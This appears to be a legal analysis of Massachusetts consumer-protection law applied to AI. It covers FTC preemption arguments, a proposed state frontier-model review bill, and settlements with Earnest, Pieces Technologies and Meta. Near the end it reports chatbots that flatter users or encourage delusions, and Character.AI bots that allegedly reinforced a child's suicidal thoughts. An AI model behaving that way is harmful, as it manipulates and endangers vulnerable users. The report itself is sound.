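Even a weak FTC statement can matter in Massachusetts, because section 2(b) of Chapter 93A directs judges to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. A supplier accused of selling a chatbot that invents facts would probably quote the sentence about hallucinations. A judge could agree that the errors were not deceptive and still find a breach of warranty. The supplier might then argue that the Attorney General's warranty regulation conflicts with federal interpretations, which section 2(c) does not allow. That argument looks weak, since the FTC said only that errors are not a violation in themselves, and failing to honor a warranty is more than an error.

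Federal policy still supports the advisory on exaggerated claims. PPC Land reports that the FTC's statement cites the agency's case against DoNotPay, which had claimed that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. The FTC's theory might even help Campbell. If AI companies implicitly promise that their systems aim for the best possible answer, she may be able to allege misrepresentation without finding an advertisement that makes that promise. But because the promise is only to aim for accuracy, the theory would help her most against a company that had secretly given its system another goal.

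The two policies are most likely to conflict over discrimination. A lender that quietly adjusts its scoring model to prevent an unintended disparate impact would be doing what the Massachusetts office wants but would risk a deception charge from the FTC. The lender could probably satisfy both by disclosing the adjustment, although Arnold & Porter's lawyers say it is unclear whether a general notice about complying with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

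### The states' reply

On July 31, 2026, Campbell and 20 other attorneys general asked the FTC not to adopt the statement. Their letter cited the advisory to support the point that developers, suppliers and users must all make sure their systems comply with the law (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The attorneys general mainly objected that AI outputs are not neutral to begin with. Companies shape them by choosing training data and tuning the model afterward, and the data may be biased. The letter cites a report on genetic risk scores that are less accurate for non-white patients because of the data behind them. In such cases, correcting the bias makes the system more accurate. The attorneys general added that companies already restrict outputs that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and that most consumers expect products to comply with the law.

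The attorneys general went too far in claiming that changes made to comply with the law never reduce accuracy. A lender that makes its model approve two groups at the same rate may make it worse at predicting who will repay, depending on the data. Even if accuracy falls, though, the FTC still has to show that the change misleads someone about something that matters to them. The attorneys general also said the FTC had cited no earlier enforcement actions consistent with its conclusion.

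On preemption, they argued that only Congress or the courts can decide that the FTC Act displaces state law. They quoted *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court said that a federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. This is a good answer to the claim that the policy statement would displace state law by itself, but it doesn't refute the FTC's underlying argument that the FTC Act already overrides any state law that requires deception. A company could make that argument in court even if the FTC never adopts the statement.

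The attorneys general also warned against a sweeping exemption for hallucinations. They wrote that as the technology improves, developers may be able to prevent these errors through design choices. If so, an error rate that buyers had to accept in 2024 might count as a defect a few years later.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) also opposed the proposal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC accused the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address discrimination makes an AI system less accurate.

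### Is general consumer law safer from preemption?

Sidley's lawyers think Massachusetts may be in a better position than states with AI-specific statutes. Massachusetts has relied on general consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws, which are harder to portray as barriers to AI innovation.

This argument seems right about the politics, since Colorado's AI statute has been the main federal target. It is less convincing as an answer to the FTC's legal theory, which depends on what a state law makes a company do to its outputs. A general law against discrimination could create the same conflict as an AI statute. Violations of Colorado's revised act also count as deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection act, and that link to consumer law has not protected Colorado.

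The risk of preemption therefore depends on the practice. It is hard to see how a ban on false advertising could force a company to deceive its customers, so that part of the advisory should be safe. The passages on disparate impact are more vulnerable. Even there, the FTC's own position makes preemption harder to establish, because a company that can satisfy both laws by disclosing what it does faces no direct conflict between them. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest that the FTC might instead argue that such laws are an "obstacle" to the purpose of the FTC Act, an argument that does not require a direct conflict.

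The Justice Department made a different argument in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. The department argued that the original version of the state's AI law compelled developers to discriminate, in violation of the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Colorado has since replaced that law, but if courts accepted the argument, it could also threaten disparate impact rules in general statutes, including the Massachusetts one.

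Congress could expressly preempt state law, and a broadly worded statute could cover Chapter 93A as it applies to AI. That became less likely in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

Ferguson's view of consumer law is now fairly close to Campbell's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson said at an event in September 2026 that this was not the time for new AI laws, and that new powers might be worth considering only if consumer protection and product liability law proved insufficient. Campbell made a similar case for using existing law in the 2024 advisory, when Ferguson was still a commissioner in the minority.

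### The state Senate's AI safety provisions

Massachusetts senators have concluded that existing law is not enough for the most extreme risks. In July 2026 they passed an economic development bill that would require leading AI labs to have their most advanced models independently reviewed at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the reviewers would look for the risk of a catastrophe, meaning 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or property damage of $1 billion or more. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt AI development. A separate annual review would check the labs' compliance.

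Chapter 93A provides for no such reviews. Campbell can sue before anyone gets hurt, but only over an unfair or deceptive practice. If a lab makes no safety claims and sells a model that does what its customers expect, she may have no grounds to sue, even if the model could help someone attack a power grid. The Senate's reviews would take place whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing. They might also help her in a Chapter 93A case, because a lab that advertised its model as safe after reviewers had published contrary evidence could hardly claim it did not know.

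The industry is divided. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI said that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect against the risks lawmakers fear. It would prefer states to follow Illinois, which requires an annual audit of whether labs follow their own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

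Governor Maura Healey's original bill did not include the reviews, and as of August 20, 2026, she and the state House still had to agree to them. If enacted, they would be AI-specific rules, which Sidley's lawyers consider easier to preempt. But they would not fit the FTC's theory well, because a lab can submit to a review and let the public see the findings without changing any of its model's answers.

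## How has the Attorney General used Chapter 93A on AI since?

Campbell's main enforcement action on AI under Chapter 93A concerns lending discrimination. On July 10, 2025, she announced that Earnest Operations, a private student loan company, would change how it tests and oversees its lending models and pay $2.5 million. The court document, *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, is an assurance of discontinuance, so no judge ruled on the allegations. Earnest denied them and denied breaking any law.

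### Earnest's lending models

Earnest makes and refinances student loans, and made personal loans until 2020. Its automated process generally had three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included "knockout rules", conditions an applicant had to meet to be eligible. The process then used a model's score to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

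The most serious allegation concerns the refinancing model, which was a scorecard. People at Earnest chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. The settlement defines an AI model as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses for automated lending decisions, which covers the scorecard even though many engineers would not call it AI. The settlement then repeats much of the definition that the advisory took from President Biden's executive order, which had been revoked by then.

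Until September 13, 2017, the scorecard included the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a school's borrowers default on their loans. Two applicants with identical finances could therefore get different scores if they had attended different schools. The Attorney General's office alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. The document does not give the size of the difference.

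In court, Earnest could have tried to show that its practice served a real business need that a less harmful practice would not meet, which is usually a defense to a disparate impact claim. It might also have argued that the claim came too late, since the Attorney General generally has four years to sue under Chapter 93A and the company had dropped the variable almost eight years before the settlement.

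Earnest used a knockout rule for much longer. Until June 30, 2023, it automatically refused anyone who did not have at least a green card, before they could submit a full application and without considering whether they could repay. The office alleged that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin, a more cautious claim than the one about race.

Until 2018, human underwriters could also override a model's recommendation on approval or price, although Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to sign off. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office alleged that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

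The office said Earnest designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If those decisions were arbitrary, automating them would make them more consistent but not fairer.

The refusal notices could also give the wrong reasons. Employees who turned down an applicant chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it had reached its decision. The advisory discusses the problem of "black box" systems in rather abstract terms, but here the problem led to a wrong explanation in a letter to a customer.

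### The failure to test

The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and did not test the effect of certain individual inputs. Earnest's own policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules. According to the office, the officer never received a written certification.

These allegations have the widest implications for other companies. The office said that Earnest's use of the default rate and its refusal notices violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and therefore Chapter 93A. It also called these practices unfair and deceptive in their own right, which would matter if federal law stopped treating unintended disparities as credit discrimination. For Earnest's failure to test its models, however, the office relied on Chapter 93A alone. On that theory, a lender could be liable for not testing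 a model even if nobody could show that the model had discriminated.

This goes further than the advisory, which says that *claiming* a system is unbiased without testing it is a misrepresentation. The office did not allege that Earnest had made such a claim. It said Earnest had mentioned its underwriting technology in advertisements, and that consumers "reasonably expected" the company to use it lawfully, with adequate procedures to reduce the risk of discrimination. Advertising the technology would therefore imply that Earnest had those procedures.

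This argument has some merit, because applicants cannot inspect a lender's model, and most would probably care if they knew nobody had checked whether it treated them fairly. But almost every advertisement could imply that the seller obeys the law. If that were enough, nearly any legal violation by a business that advertises would be deceptive, and the Supreme Judicial Court's limits in the Boston staircase case would have very little effect. The document doesn't quote any of Earnest's advertisements, so it is hard to tell whether they promised anything more specific. The office might have had an easier time arguing that using untested models on people's loan applications was unfair, whatever the advertisements implied.

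The document never mentions the advisory. Its closest reference is a requirement that Earnest's oversight program reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for AI. The office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), does mention the advisory near the end.

Earnest could not have learned from the advisory that the default rate and the green card rule were a problem, because it had stopped using both before April 2024. The office still alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that these practices were unlawful, which is the condition for civil penalties. This fits the office's position that the advisory only described existing law. The office never had to prove that Earnest had notice from another source, such as the federal credit rules.

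### What Earnest agreed to do

Campbell can decide how to use the $2.5 million. She may pay some of it to consumers, but the settlement does not require her to. Borrowers can still sue Earnest themselves, because the settlement releases only the Attorney General's claims.

Earnest must test its lending models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of its models that records their algorithms, underlying data, parameters, dates of use and test results. An internal oversight team with a named chair is responsible for this work. Anyone at the company must be able to report concerns about bias to the team without retaliation.

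Earnest must also stop using default rates and school rankings as inputs. It cannot ask applicants for access to their social media accounts or use the green card rule in another model. It must have a way to check the accuracy of every reason it gives in a refusal notice. It must also have "methods to ensure the use of interpretable models", which could rule out some complex models even if they predict default better.

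Earnest has 180 days to review its compliance, then 90 days to fix any problems and 60 more to report to the office. It must then submit annual reports for three years, and these requirements may burden the company more than the payment.

Other lenders do not have to follow these terms, but the terms are the most detailed indication of what the office considers adequate. They support the view of Sidley Austin's lawyers that the office favors formal governance programs. They also require Earnest to retrain or modify its models where necessary to comply with anti-discrimination law. Doing so without telling customers could conflict with the FTC's proposed policy on accuracy.

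### A case about exaggerated claims

As of early December 2026, Campbell does not appear to have brought a Chapter 93A case over false claims about the quality of an AI product. Her enforcement record therefore does not support the Sidley lawyers' other inference, that her office is especially focused on exaggerated claims about AI.

A Texas settlement is an example of what such a case might look like. In September 2024, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data to summarize. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

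Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. As with Earnest, no court ruled on the claims.

In Massachusetts, this would fit naturally under the advisory's item on misrepresentation, and the Attorney General might not need to establish the true error rate. Even if a company finds no severe errors in a random sample of outputs, it needs to have checked about 300,000 to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. A company that had checked only a few thousand would have had little basis for claiming that rate. The argument would then be about what counts as "severe", so the Texas settlement's requirement to define the figures is useful.

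Such a case would also be easier to explain to a judge than the one against Earnest. The seller chose the number and put it in its marketing, so nobody would have to infer a promise from a general reference to technology.

### *Commonwealth v. Meta*

Campbell's largest Chapter 93A case about software was against Meta over Instagram. The claims were about addictive design and misleading assurances of safety. AI was not the central issue, but the case matters for AI companies because it tested a federal defense that some of them may want to use.

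Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act says that an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over a defamatory post by one of its users. Meta argued that Section 230 also covered its decisions about how to display posts, including notifications and autoplaying videos. It said those features could not addict anyone without users' posts.

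In *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms*, the Supreme Judicial Court rejected that argument. It held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would make the company liable for the content of what it published. The claim about addictive design did not meet that test, because the alleged harm came from the features, whatever the posts contained. The claims about misleading safety assurances were simpler because they concerned Meta's own statements.

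The state also accused Meta of saying it kept children under 13 off Instagram while knowing hundreds of thousands of them had accounts. The court let that claim proceed too, along with a claim that Meta unfairly refused to invest in effective age checks.

The ruling was narrow. At that stage the court had to assume the state's allegations were true, and it declined to consider Meta's other grounds for dismissal. It also left open whether a claim could avoid Section 230 simply because it was about product design. The Massachusetts judges said they were not persuaded by the reasoning of a federal trial court in California, which had taken a broader view of the immunity in similar cases.

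One part of the ruling helps defendants, because the court held that Section 230 protects companies from having to go through a lawsuit as well as from liability. A company that loses on this defense can appeal immediately instead of waiting for the case to end. Campbell sued Meta in October 2023, and the court decided the appeal two and a half years later.

The court did not say how Section 230 applies to chatbots. A claim that a chatbot's design makes teenagers use it compulsively would closely resemble the claim against Instagram. A claim over what the chatbot told someone would be about content, so it would depend on who provided it. The company's own model writes the replies, so it is difficult to argue that they came from someone else. The company could answer that the user's prompts or a user-created character shaped the reply, but the court noted that a service loses its immunity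 if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

### The settlement with Meta

The case did not go to trial. On August 26, 2026, Campbell and attorneys general from across the country announced a $17.1 billion settlement with Meta. According to her office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026), Massachusetts would get about $366 million over ten years and could get up to $516 million. The guaranteed amount includes money for separate claims about Facebook's handling of user data in the Cambridge Analytica affair.

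Teenagers would have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta would also have to hide like counts on their posts and introduce better age checks. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California entered a consent judgment the same day. Campbell's office said it and Meta would jointly ask the court to approve the settlement and end the Massachusetts case.

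The potential penalties help explain why companies settle such cases. The state said more than 300,000 Massachusetts teenagers used Instagram every day. If a court had counted 300,000 violations, one per user, the maximum civil penalty of $5,000 each would have totaled $1.5 billion. A court might have counted differently or imposed far less, but Meta could not be sure it would.

None of the advisory's six items mentions addictive design, so the Meta case shows that the office is willing to use Chapter 93A against software in ways the list does not cover. Because of the settlement, the courts will probably not decide in this case whether such a design is unfair, but they may do so in a similar suit that Campbell's office has pending against TikTok. GBH's *Meta settlement brings Mass up to 516m new limits for teens* (2026) reports that state legislators were also negotiating a bill on young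 people's use of social media, which could apply to companies that had not settled.

### Chatbots and deepfakes

On the day of the Meta settlement, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Campbell's work in this area so far consists of letters and an investigation, which do not establish that anyone broke the law.

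In August 2025, the Attorney General and her counterparts in most other states wrote to search engines and payment companies about sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent. They asked search engines to do more to keep users away from tools for making these images, and payment companies to cut off the sellers. The advisory's item on faked audio and video does not cover this harm. The letters were requests, which the companies could decline without breaching any order.

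In December 2025, Campbell and dozens of other attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions, sometimes with serious consequences. They asked for safeguards such as independent audits and warned that failing to act might violate state law. Like the advisory, the letter puts companies on notice but cannot add to their duties under state law.

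The investigation of Character.AI has gone further. Its users talk to chatbot characters, some of which could present themselves as therapists or doctors. Massachusetts and several other states began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The lawsuit alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn the child into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

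The Illinois Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the states had found "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Under Chapter 93A, a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist may be deceptive, and a design that makes a lonely child dependent on the chatbot might be unfair for much the same reasons the state gave in the Instagram case. Campbell has not filed such a claim.

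The company's bankruptcy made its data the more urgent problem. On October 14, 2026, Campbell and other attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court asking for privacy and safety protections in any sale and reserving the right to challenge one. The states worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access to some features. These protections may matter more than a penalty, since a bankrupt company may have little money to pay one.

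In November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's plan to auction users' data on December 1, including chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) does not include Massachusetts, although Campbell could have objected separately. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that a company had already bid $10 million, one day after it was formed, and that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.
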